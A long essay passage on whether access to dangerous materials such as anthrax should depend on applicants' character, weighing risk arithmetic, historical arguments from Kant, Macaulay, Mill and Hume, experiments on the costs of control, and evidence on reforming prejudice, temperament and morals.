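The physician John Sotos used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it. He counted about 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021).

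That figure is alarming, but Sotos assumed a technique that nobody had yet described, and five articles on genetics are poor evidence that someone could make and spread a plague. The one in a million is also a guess. The earlier model that Sotos extended used one in ten million, which would turn 3.8 years into about 38. A gatekeeper who uses the formula should try several values of m and see whether the decision changes.

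### What a lottery would do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and the gatekeeper admits 100 of them at random. If m, the chance that any one person misuses the access, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one misuse falls from 63% to about 1%. Halving m for those 100 people would lower it further to about 0.5%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from admitting fewer people.

A committee that rejected 99 of every 100 applicants for poor character would see very little misuse even if its test were worthless, and it would probably credit the test. The fair comparison for a character condition is therefore a lottery that admits the same number of people.

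Partial restriction may achieve almost nothing. If m is 1 in 10,000, cutting the number of users from a million to half a million leaves misuse almost certain. To keep the chance of misuse below one in ten, the gatekeeper could admit only about 1,050 people.

So far, every applicant has had the same m, which is unrealistic and understates how useful character tests could be. Suppose one of the 10,000 applicants is certain to misuse the access and the other 9,999 never would. The average m is still 1 in 10,000. A lottery for 100 places would turn away 9,900 people and still admit the dangerous applicant one time in a hundred, while a perfect character test would turn away only the dangerous applicant.

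*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a more realistic example, starting with 2,755 people and families rich enough to pay a billion dollars for a plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance, that period would fall to 4.2 years. Finding that one person would help more than any general improvement in the other 2,754. A character test can therefore do much better than a lottery, but only if the danger comes from a few people and the test can identify them.

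### Groups, accidents and good intentions

The formula is exact only if people act independently, and often they don't. Suppose the 10,000 people work in 100 teams of 100, and in each team either everyone takes part in a misuse or nobody does. If each person's chance of taking part is still 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one misuse falls from 63% to 1%. But any misuse would now involve at least 100 people, who could do things together that none of them could do alone. Bostrom imagines a germ that could kill billions and that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. He mentions that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda tried to get biological and nuclear weapons. A group like that can also send several members to apply, and if the director finds out about one of them, she ought to look again at the others.

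One misuse can also lead to others. Bostrom suggests that once somebody has destroyed a city, the idea will be familiar everywhere and more people will think of doing it. This raises the number of misuses to expect after the first, but does not change the chance of the first.

Accidents are a separate danger from deliberate misuse. Harris quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that in a global village there will be "global village idiots", and that one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence and negligence may be as much of a problem as wickedness. If each person in a laboratory of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a germ and a 4 in 10,000 chance of releasing it by accident, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. Improving everyone's character enough to halve the chance of misuse would reduce the total only to about 4.4%, unless better people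 were also more careful. A physical safeguard, such as a second lock on the freezer, might reduce the risk more.

Some harm comes from people who mean well and work carefully. Suppose twenty scientists know how to make a dangerous virus, and each must judge whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting this wrong, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) when any of them can publish alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) shows that when people in this position act on their own judgement, they will take such a step too often, even if all of them care only about the common good. All twenty scientists would pass a character test, so it would be more useful to require them to agree before anyone publishes.

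### What refusal costs

The risk of granting access has to be weighed against the benefits. Suppose that someone who misused a germ would kill 5,000 people on average. If m is 1 in 10,000, admitting one more person causes half a death on average, so it is worth admitting a researcher whose work can be expected to save more than half a life. If a misuser would kill only five people, as the anthrax letters of 2001 did, there is one death on average for every 2,000 people admitted, and a strict condition would be hard to defend. But if the germ could kill a billion, each admission causes 100,000 deaths on average, and hardly any research would justify that.

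The benefit of access is as uncertain as m. Harris complains that advocates of caution forget the people dying every day whom faster research might have saved. He lists antidotes to engineered diseases among the things research might provide, so some of the work a gatekeeper refuses would have been defensive. In Sotos's model, better defences reduce the number of people able to end civilisation. Secrecy can also weaken computer defences, because an engineer cannot repair a flaw nobody tells her about, while a burglar who has found it himself keeps using it. But the loss depends on who takes the place. If the director turns away Ines, the reformed burglar, and appoints somebody equally good, medicine loses almost nothing and the loss falls mainly on Ines.

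Restriction also leaves few people with the knowledge. Russell said that science helps those who hold power get what they want. A small group with sole access to a powerful technology has an advantage over everyone else, and even a very small group can be dangerous. Sotos counts only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so in a given year, the risk would be about 2% a year, twice the risk from 100 laboratory workers who each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Bostrom points out that ordinary motives can be enough to start a nuclear war, because a leader who fears attack has a reason to strike first.

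### Knowledge that people can get elsewhere

A gatekeeper reduces N only by the number of people they turn away who cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose fifty laboratories each give 200 people access to a germ, 10,000 in all, and one conscientious director cuts her list to 20. The chance of at least one misuse falls only from 63.2% to 62.5%, even though most of the people she turned away have lost their access.

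Information is harder to restrict than germs. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. As Bostrom describes it, few would listen unless Szilard explained the danger, but explaining it spread the idea. Spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, but it would probably have managed without them within another year or two. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. Persson and Savulescu give the example of Australian scientists who accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed nearly every infected mouse, and whose results anyone could read on the internet.

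A stopgap can still be valuable. The principle of the atomic bomb is in textbooks, but plutonium remains scarce, so a government can still restrict the material. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to certain laboratories more closely could make a real difference while a new technique still requires rare equipment and skill, and that the delay would give others time to prepare defences. The case for a character condition is probably strongest then, because the harm would be enormous, few people would have access anyway, and nobody could easily get it elsewhere. Once any competent student can repeat the work in a kitchen, testing professionals' characters is mostly a waste of effort.

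### Harm without wrongdoers

All of this concerns harm that a few people do. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, objects that Persson and Savulescu misunderstand the ecological crisis, which comes from the ordinary conduct of very many people. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, he argues that people do much of the damage by using technology in the normal way, and he criticises another scholar for taking Jonas to mean that the real danger is misuse. Coyne says that he rarely sees the harm he does, because factories pollute somewhere else and his rubbish goes to a distant landfill.

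Persson and Savulescu compare climate change to a lawn that many people ruin by each walking across it now and then, so that nobody feels responsible. They hope that stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice would help. Bostrom's treatment of such cases suggests that the help would be limited. He imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

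Coyne's objection does not affect the case for guarding anthrax, since one person with a flask can do the damage, but it does limit the dangers for which a character condition is useful. The formula gives the chance that at least one person does something terrible, so it does not cover harms that build up from many small acts, such as car journeys. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* classes antibiotic resistance with climate change, as a threat that comes from people's reluctance to change their habits. A kind doctor who prescribes antibiotics too readily contributes to it, and a limit on prescriptions would restrain her better than an inquiry into her morals. Similarly, selling petrol only to people of good character would hardly reduce emissions, assuming most people would qualify.

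## Consider the case against making people wait for virtue

Even where the danger justifies restricting access, as it does with anthrax, requiring good character has a drawback that locking the freezer does not, because it makes people wait until somebody judges them good enough. Some philosophers have argued that people made to wait like this never become ready. Others have argued that good rules should work even on bad people, in which case nobody needs to wait.

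### Learning to swim on dry land

Kant made the complaint about waiting in a footnote to his book on religion, published in 1793. He disliked hearing clever men say that a certain people was not yet ripe for freedom, or that a landowner's serfs were not, or that mankind was not ready for freedom of belief. His argument was roughly this:

1. People become fit for freedom only through their own efforts.
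2. They can make those efforts only if they are already free.
3. So if rulers withhold freedom until people are fit for it, freedom will never come.

Kant admitted that people's first attempts at freedom would be crude, and would usually bring more pain and danger than living under the orders and care of others. He did not protest when rulers, under the pressure of circumstances, put freedom off for a very long time. He objected to the principle that some people are essentially unfit for freedom, which lets rulers keep postponing it. Kant would not mind if a director turned Paul away this year because he has only ever handled yeast, but he would object if she told Paul that he was the sort of person who could never qualify.

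The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay made this point in an 1825 essay on the poet John Milton. He was defending the English revolution of the 1640s against critics who dwelt on its plundering soldiers and smashed cathedral windows. He compared politicians who thought no people should be free until they were fit for freedom to a fool who would not go into the water until he could swim. (Maimonides had used his example of the drowning pearl diver to argue the opposite.) Macaulay also compared a newly freed people to northern soldiers who camp in wine country. The soldiers are drunk at first, but within a few months they drink less than they did at home.

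These comparisons are not evidence, and no amount of bloodshed after a revolution could have counted against Macaulay's view. He held that oppression makes people ignorant and ferocious, so the worse their crimes, the surer he was that they had needed a revolution. The comparison with the soldiers also depends on people being able to recover from their mistakes and do better, as a drunk man can the next day.

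### What Macaulay and Mill said about India

Eight years later Macaulay was helping to govern India, whose people were not free. In *Government of India*, a speech to the House of Commons in July 1833, he defended a bill that kept the East India Company, a trading corporation, as the country's ruler. He said that people everywhere in Europe were competent to hold some share of political power, but that India could not have representative institutions. His main evidence was that nobody disagreed, not even James Mill, a historian of India and a committed democrat, who had told a parliamentary committee that representative government there was "utterly out of the question". Instead, India would have what Macaulay called "an enlightened and paternal despotism".

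He did not want the despotism to last for ever. He was proud of a clause in the bill under which no Indian would be barred from office because of colour, descent or religion, and he attacked those who would keep Indians ignorant in order to keep them submissive. But he wanted Indians to enter high office "by slow degrees", and said he did not know whether they would ever demand European institutions. The first Indian to enter the senior civil service, Satyendranath Tagore, passed its examination thirty years later, and had to go to London to sit it. Reformers had hoped to make the government answer to an Indian public, but according to *The Crisis of Liberal Reform in India* (Ehrlich, 2018), the Act of 1833 ended such efforts for a generation.

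The same speech contains good evidence against the people who were judging India's readiness. Macaulay said that the Company's first rulers, clerks and captains who had acquired kingdoms within months, were "profuse and rapacious, imperious and corrupt". He thought this was natural in men who had risen so fast, and that their successors had become honest. So he believed that the British had learned to use power well after they had it, harming Indians in the process, but he did not conclude that Indians could learn the same way.

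James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, worked for the Company for 35 years. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He excluded children and what he called backward states of society from this principle. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to rule "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. In his view, the principle of liberty applied only once people could improve through free and equal discussion.

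Mill applied that last condition to whole societies, so it depended on a person's status rather than their ability. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy ran newspapers in Calcutta in the 1820s and petitioned against a law restricting the press. He was plainly capable of free discussion, yet he would have remained subject to the despotism with everyone else. Mill also relied on the despot to report whether the despotism was working.

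Macaulay and Mill show how a sensible "not yet" can turn into "never" without anyone deciding it should. Kant's concession is safe only if the gatekeeper tells people what they must do to qualify, lets each of them try, and does not gain from refusing them. The Company's officials had salaries and careers that depended on India not being ready. In a laboratory the conflict of interest is usually smaller, but a senior scientist may still have an interest in deciding that a talented rival needs another two years.

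### Where mistakes cannot be undone

Kant's argument is weaker for anthrax than for political liberty. A nation that elects a bad government can usually get rid of it, and its citizens suffer most of the harm from their own mistake. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk apparently failed to replace an exhaust filter, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood and killed at least 66 people. The workers no doubt learned from the accident, but the people who died had not agreed to risk their lives so that others could learn.

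People are also born with a claim to freedom, but not to anthrax. Kant thought that God created people for freedom, so treating them as permanently unfit for it usurped God's place. Refusing Ines still harms her, as Averroes's thirsty man suggests, but it is closer to refusing someone a job than to keeping her in serfdom.

Kant's second step also fails here. People can learn to handle dangerous things carefully by practising on harmless ones, even if nobody can practise self-government without governing. Graded access gives a person a little power at first, and more as she shows that she can handle it. Macaulay's fool was wrong to stay out of the water, but he could have started at the shallow end. Paul, for example, might spend six months growing a harmless soil bacterium under the full rules for anthrax, logging every flask and reporting every spill. He could then move to the weakened strain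 that vets use to vaccinate cattle, then to the dangerous strain with an experienced colleague beside him, and only then work alone. At each stage, the harm his mistakes could do to other people would be tolerable.

Graded access answers most of the objection, because people practise while they wait. But it is much better at teaching care than at revealing malice, since the early stages offer a murderer nothing she wants. Ruth, for example, would take good care of the cattle vaccine. Similarly, missile crews practise launches without missiles, and the drill can't show whether somebody would obey a real order or try to launch without one.

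A clean record is also weak evidence that a trainee is safe. Someone with a 45% chance of a serious lapse each year would still get through five years without one about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, five clean years rule out only yearly chances above 45%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 clean years. Supervisors learn more from small lapses, such as an unlabelled flask or a late log entry, because these happen often enough to count, but they can learn only about a trainee's habits this way, and very little about whether the trainee holds a grudge.

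Grading access works better for materials than for information. If Paul does badly with the vaccine strain, the director can take back his key, but she could not take back a recipe for making the bacterium deadlier. A single mistake in admitting someone to that kind of knowledge may therefore be impossible to correct.

### Rules for knaves and devils

If rules could make bad people behave well, the director could stop worrying about who was good. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. The constitution should then make it in his interest to serve the public. Otherwise, Hume wrote, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, a founder of the United States, later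 borrowed the maxim.

Hume found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", since he did not think most people were knaves. He explained it by the way people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains a man in private life, but much less in a party, because his own side will applaud whatever he does for it. An assembly also acts as its majority votes, so if self-interest moves the majority, the whole body behaves as if nobody in it were honest.

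This explanation does not fit Ruth, a microbiologist alone with a freezer, because she has no party to applaud her. The maxim applies to her for a simpler reason, which is that a knave in her position could do harm alone, while a knave in parliament needs a majority. Hume's own reason fits the laboratory's owners better, whether they are a company or a ministry, because loyal colleagues may do things for an institution that they would be ashamed to do for themselves.

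In *Federalist* 51 (1788), one of a series of essays urging Americans to adopt their constitution, James Madison wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Since they are not, he wanted to give each branch of government the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would counteract ambition. Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that even a nation of devils could set up a working state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for its own protection but secretly hopes to be exempt from them. A good constitution makes these selfish aims check each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

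Mill applied the same thinking to poisons in *On Liberty*. Poisons have honest uses, so he opposed banning them. He also opposed requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, which would be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He suggested that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, which nobody has to judge the buyer's character to do. This would hardly inconvenience honest buyers, but it would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

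All of these schemes work by giving people something to lose, so the case for ignoring character is weakest where the danger is greatest, with people whom such losses don't deter. Kant's devils obey because they want to survive. The people in Nick Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so they would not make good citizens of Kant's state. A register would not deter a poisoner who meant to die with his victims. The only useful measures against someone like that are those that work whatever he wants, such as a physical barrier or keeping him out of the building.

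Requiring two people for every dangerous step is a safeguard that does not depend on fear. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to misuse the anthrax, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both are willing is 1 in 100 million. No test of character could plausibly reach that figure. This figure holds only if the second person is watching and understands what she sees, and the two are not friends who share a cause.

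The same calculation shows why character still matters, because a two-person rule reduces the danger more when the staff are more honest. If half the staff were knaves, a quarter of the pairs would consist of two knaves, and the rule would only halve the danger. With 1 knave in 10,000, it divides the danger by 10,000. Hume's own account of the British constitution also depends on some people already being honest, although he does not draw attention to this. He thought the House of Commons had enough power to overpower the Crown, but did not do so because the Crown could offer its members well-paid offices. Even so, the Crown needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house" to win the votes.

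In *Federalist* 57, Madison wrote that a constitution should aim first to find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then to take the best precautions for keeping them virtuous while they hold power. He relied on elections to find them, and pointed out that the constitution set no qualification of wealth, birth, religion or profession for candidates. Most states at the time, however, let only men with property vote, and slaves had no say. His precautions included frequent elections and making legislators live under their own laws. The equivalent for a laboratory would be to choose people with some care and then guard the freezer as if they had proved untrustworthy.

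### What distrust does to good people

Treating everyone as a knave may itself do harm. The economist Bruno Frey warned that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves, and experimenters have tested a similar claim.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had people play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to the other, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice open or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. A knave would give only what he had to, so a principal who believed Hume's maxim would always require the minimum.

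Bowles (2008) reports in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* that most agents gave less when the principal insisted on a minimum. Principals who insisted on a minimum of 5 earned about half as much as those who set none, and those who insisted on 10 earned about a third less. More than half the agents who faced a minimum gave only that amount. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the demand as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20 the loss almost disappeared, because the required amount was nearly as much as agents gave out of goodwill. Agents also reacted much less when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it.

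Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) found smaller effects when they repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times. Control still discouraged some people, but usually not enough to outweigh what the principal gained from it. Together, the two studies suggest that people do resent control, and that how much they resent it varies a good deal with the people and the setting.

Herz and Zihlmann (*Adverse effects of control*, 2025) studied work closer to ordinary employment. They introduced a control on people already doing paid tasks online, and performance fell, mainly on the difficult tasks. That is a worry for laboratories, where much of the work is difficult and a supervisor cannot easily see whether someone is giving it full attention.

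Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and concluded that incentives and moral motives usually interfere with each other, though in a few cases they reinforce each other. In his best-known example, six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. The share of late parents doubled, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. When the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, the parents kept coming late.

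Weak penalties seem to be especially bad. Rural Colombians who lived off a forest played a game in which each decided how much to take from a shared forest. At first they took much less than a selfish player would have. Some groups were then given a limit, with inspections and a fine too small to deter a selfish player. They kept to the limit for about two rounds, but by the last three they were taking almost exactly what a selfish player would. Groups whose members could talk to each other, but faced no penalties, took less than before. A laboratory that makes staff fill in an annual loyalty form that nobody reads may likewise weaken their loyalty.

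Bowles's cases also suggest how to make controls less insulting. In one German experiment, investors sent money to a partner and could threaten a fine if too little came back. The threat reduced what partners returned by 8% when investors asked for a fair share, and by 38% when they asked for most of the gains. Students in Japan cooperated more when they knew that anyone who didn't would be punished, since they were then less likely to be the only ones making an effort. People also accept some kinds of control more readily than others. A study by Katrin Schmelz and Bowles, reported in Mother Jones (2026), found that enforced climate rules, such as limits on heating or meat, provoked 52% more backlash than Covid rules did. Schmelz said that trust in leaders could soften the reaction.

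So a gatekeeper has reason to apply a safeguard to everyone. If the director puts a camera over Ines's bench because of an old burglary, she is judging Ines in a way she wouldn't be if cameras filmed the whole staff, herself included. A character condition is personal by design, so it may offend more than a lock. It might also have the opposite effect, since someone who passes learns that her colleagues trust her. None of these experiments tested that.

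These studies have another limit when applied to dangerous materials. They mostly measured averages, such as how generous or punctual people were, but a laboratory's worst outcome depends on its worst member. Suppose a safeguard stops a share s of attempted misuses, and the resentment it causes multiplies the number of attempts by k. The safeguard still reduces misuse as long as k(1 − s) is less than 1. If it stops nine attempts in ten, resentment would have to make attempts ten times as common to cancel the benefit, and nothing in these studies suggests an effect that large. If it stops only half, a doubling like the one in Haifa would cancel the benefit.

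Accidents are a more realistic worry, because preventing them depends on goodwill. A technician who feels like a suspect may do exactly what the rules require and not mention that her glove tore. The laboratory of 100 people discussed earlier had a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster, mostly from accidents. If a new system of searches stopped nine misuses in ten, but made people resentful enough to raise each person's chance of an accident from 4 to 5 in 10,000, the chance of a disaster would rise slightly, to about 5.0%. Before installing such a system, the director should ask the technicians which problems they would stop reporting.

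## Choose between reforming people and selecting them

Cameras and searches can damage staff goodwill in a laboratory, so a director might prefer staff who need less watching. She could try to reform the staff she has by sending them on a course about prejudice, paying for therapy, teaching them ethics or, if one is ever developed, giving them a drug that improves character. Reform could serve as a condition of access only if it changed what people do as well as what they say, and if the change lasted as long as their access.

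### Changing prejudices

Psychologists measure prejudice by asking people about their views, or by timing them as they sort words and pictures. Someone who pairs Muslim names with unpleasant words faster than with pleasant ones has what psychologists call an implicit bias, whatever he says about Muslims. After a lawsuit over discrimination, people often call for training to reduce this bias.

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, and most of the studies concerned relations between groups. No kind of procedure changed scores on implicit measures by as much as 0.3 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). Attempts to directly weaken a biased association changed behaviour by only 0.1 standard deviations. There was no sign that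 improving scores improved behaviour, though crude measures could have hidden a link. Four-fifths of the samples consisted entirely of students, and researchers followed only about 7% of the samples beyond a single session.

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020), a wider review, covered 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which would move an American who rates his warmth towards black people at 40 out of 100 to about 48. But the average was 0.61 in the smallest fifth of the studies and only 0.19 in the largest fifth, and an effect of 0.19 would move him to 44. The gap is probably because small studies tend to be published only when they find a large effect. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay people warmed by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1984 and 2016 without any nationwide training.

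Only 7% of the outcomes measured in these experiments were behaviour. Three-quarters of the experiments tested something brief and cheap, such as imagining a pleasant meeting with an immigrant, and researchers checked the effect a month later in just 1% of those. In one large trial, a multinational company gave its employees an hour of online diversity training. Behaviour changed mainly among women and minorities, while white men behaved much as before.

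Putting people together for weeks has sometimes worked better. In Nigeria, Christians and Muslims who took a 16-week computer course in mixed classes held the same attitudes as before but discriminated less in experimental games. In Iraq, a researcher added Muslims to some Christian football teams. Six months later, Christians from those teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than Christians from all-Christian teams (Lowe 2025, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*). But they were no more likely to go to a mixed social event or give money to a mixed charity.

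Lowe combined 41 experiments on contact between groups that researchers had registered in advance. The average effect was 0.08, roughly enough to raise the share of people who behave tolerantly from 50% to 54%. Contact improved participants' relations with the people they met more than their view of the whole group. Paluck and colleagues had noticed several trials in which behaviour changed but attitudes did not. Lowe found that survey answers improved more than behaviour, perhaps because participants told researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a review of field experiments, found a larger average effect on attitudes, 0.37. Lowe's figure seems more reliable because he counted only the outcomes that researchers had committed to in advance, which made failures harder to hide.

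Contact can also backfire. In *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) randomly assigned young Lebanese people and young Syrian refugees to mixed or separate classes in a support programme. Two weeks after the classes ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice than those from separate classes, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture.

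Conversation takes less time than a football season, and AI systems can now provide it. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk to an AI system about either immigration or smartphones. Prejudice in the immigration group was 0.12 lower immediately afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports that 30–40% of the effect remained after five weeks.

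If the director sat Tomas beside a colleague who distrusts people from Tomas's country, the colleague might well come to trust Tomas but go on suspecting the others. Even that would help a laboratory, where people mostly have to get on with particular colleagues. But nearly all of this research is about hostility towards groups. It doesn't help with the scientist who trusts his own safety routine despite every accident report, and that prejudice is probably more likely to start an outbreak than hostility towards a group.

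### Changing passions and traits

The best evidence that people can learn to control anger comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men there who were involved in crime and violence. Public draws assigned each man to eight weeks of group therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. The groups met three times a week, led mostly by former fighters and criminals. The men practised managing anger, planning ahead and behaving like ordinary members of society.

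One month later, antisocial behaviour such as theft, fighting and carrying weapons was about 0.25 standard deviations lower among men who had received only therapy than among those who had received nothing. The difference had shrunk to 0.08 after a year, but after ten years it was 0.20, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For men who had received both therapy and cash, it was 0.25. Both groups reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the men who had received nothing. The researchers had asked other scholars for predictions, and almost all expected therapy alone to have no effect after ten years.

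Nearly all the improvement was in the quarter of the men who had behaved worst at the start. Therapy alone lowered their antisocial behaviour by 0.91, and therapy with cash lowered it by 1.25. That is encouraging for anyone worried about the worst member of a group. But the figures are self-reported, and a similar programme for teenagers in Chicago halved arrests while it ran but lost most of its effect afterwards.

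After ten years, the men who had received therapy and cash were more patient than the untreated men. Blattman and colleagues found weaker evidence that therapy had improved self-control, and no evidence that the men's values had changed. In the Greek philosophers' terms, therapy may have made the men more continent without making them more virtuous. Continence would be enough for a hot-tempered technician who might throw a flask. But Ruth, who is waiting for a safe chance to poison her colleague, already controls herself very well, and more patience might make her more dangerous.

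Personality also changes during treatment. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) found 207 studies that had measured this change, mainly in patients receiving clinical treatment. The average effect size was 0.37 over about 24 weeks, and the change persisted at follow-up. The type of therapy made little difference. Patients with anxiety changed most, and patients in treatment for substance use changed least. Roberts remarks that few therapists seem to aim to change personality, so a programme designed to do so might achieve more.

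The textbook chapter *Personality Change* (W. W. Norton) reports that the gains from therapy were chiefly in emotional stability and extraversion. It also mentions another review that linked being in therapy with more neuroticism and less conscientiousness. The biosecurity board NSABB wanted emotional stability in people who handle dangerous germs, so therapy could make some applicants more suitable. It is less clear that therapy makes people more honest, since someone can be emotionally stable and extraverted but still dishonest.

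Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a cheaper method, a three-month smartphone coaching programme, with 1,523 people who each chose a trait to change. Those who wanted more of a trait, such as conscientiousness, reported a gain of about half a standard deviation, while their friends, relatives and partners saw a gain of 0.35 standard deviations. People who wanted less of a trait also thought they had succeeded, but those who knew them saw no clear difference. The changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended.

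These people had volunteered because they wanted to change. If the director makes coaching compulsory, some of her applicants will take part only to get access.

### Teaching people ethics

If studying ethics made people good, professors of ethics should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects on matters such as voting, giving blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these, they checked the answers against actual conduct. The ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and giving to charity, but they did not clearly behave better on any issue. The study was not an experiment, so it is possible that ethics attracts people who would otherwise have behaved worse.

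Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

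So a short lesson can change conduct, at least when it asks for one specific, easy action. A class on why people should report torn gloves would probably help a laboratory more than a general course on virtue.

An examination at the end would show little about character. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon imagine a woman called Matilda who asks a newspaper columnist how to live well, receives a long list of advice, and accepts all of it without wondering why any of it is true. Matilda would get full marks in the laboratory's ethics test but would not know what to do about a problem that was not on the list.

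### Drugs that might improve morals

Persson and Savulescu think that human morals have fallen behind human technology. They propose a more direct remedy called "moral bioenhancement", which means using drugs or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and more just. No suitable drug exists. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson quotes Persson and Savulescu's 2012 admission that nobody had found a method with precise enough effects, and that perhaps nobody ever would.

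The candidates so far are unimpressive. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no such effect overall. It is also doubtful that more trust would be an improvement in a laboratory that employs Ruth. One antidepressant made volunteers more reluctant to harm people in imaginary dilemmas, but it also made them more willing to accept unfair offers, which doesn't suggest a stronger sense of justice. Propranolol, a heart drug, lowered implicit racial bias in a small trial, but given the review by Forscher and colleagues, that result is little reason to expect better behaviour.

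The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, doubts that changing people's feelings improves their morals. Beer can make us affectionate and whisky can make us brave, sometimes at just the right moment, but nobody calls them moral enhancers. On many accounts, acting morally means acting for the right reasons, so to improve morals a drug would have to make people brave only in a good cause. Sparrow admits that someone who judges actions only by their results may be satisfied with less. A gatekeeper who cares only about safe use could take that view too, but she would still need a drug that worked in every situation that might arise in the laboratory.

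John Harris objected that such a drug would take away what he called the "freedom to fall". He thought that people must be able to do wrong if their good actions are to be their own. Persson and Savulescu replied that some people are kind by nature, and that we do not think them unfree. Their argument, as Sparrow reports it, runs roughly like this:

1. Either a choice can be free even though earlier causes determined it, or it cannot.
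2. If it can, then a choice can be free even though a drug helped to determine it.
3. If it cannot, and naturally kind people are nevertheless free, then their kindness does not determine what they choose.
4. In that case, kindness produced by a drug would not determine what people choose either.
5. So people who took the drug would be as free as people who are naturally kind.

Persson and Savulescu also imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only to stop someone from forming the desire to do something seriously immoral. They conceded that the machine would reduce the freedom of anyone it stopped, though not of people who chose to act well. But they argued that preventing harm to others could justify this, as it justifies many laws.

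Sparrow disagrees that people the God machine never stopped would still be free. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Whoever controlled the God machine would have the same power over everyone. Sparrow thinks teaching differs from giving someone a drug, because a teacher owes the pupil reasons, and the pupil can argue back and may change the teacher's mind.

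In a laboratory, Harris's objection seems weak. A lock on the freezer takes away Ruth's freedom to steal anthrax, and few people would mind. Sparrow's objection is more serious. He warns that governments would find it easier to make people docile than good. The same goes for employers. A docile technician might never steal anything, but she might also keep quiet when the director broke the rules. Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to improve themselves, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, but an applicant who takes a drug because she will otherwise lose the job is only partly like Ulysses.

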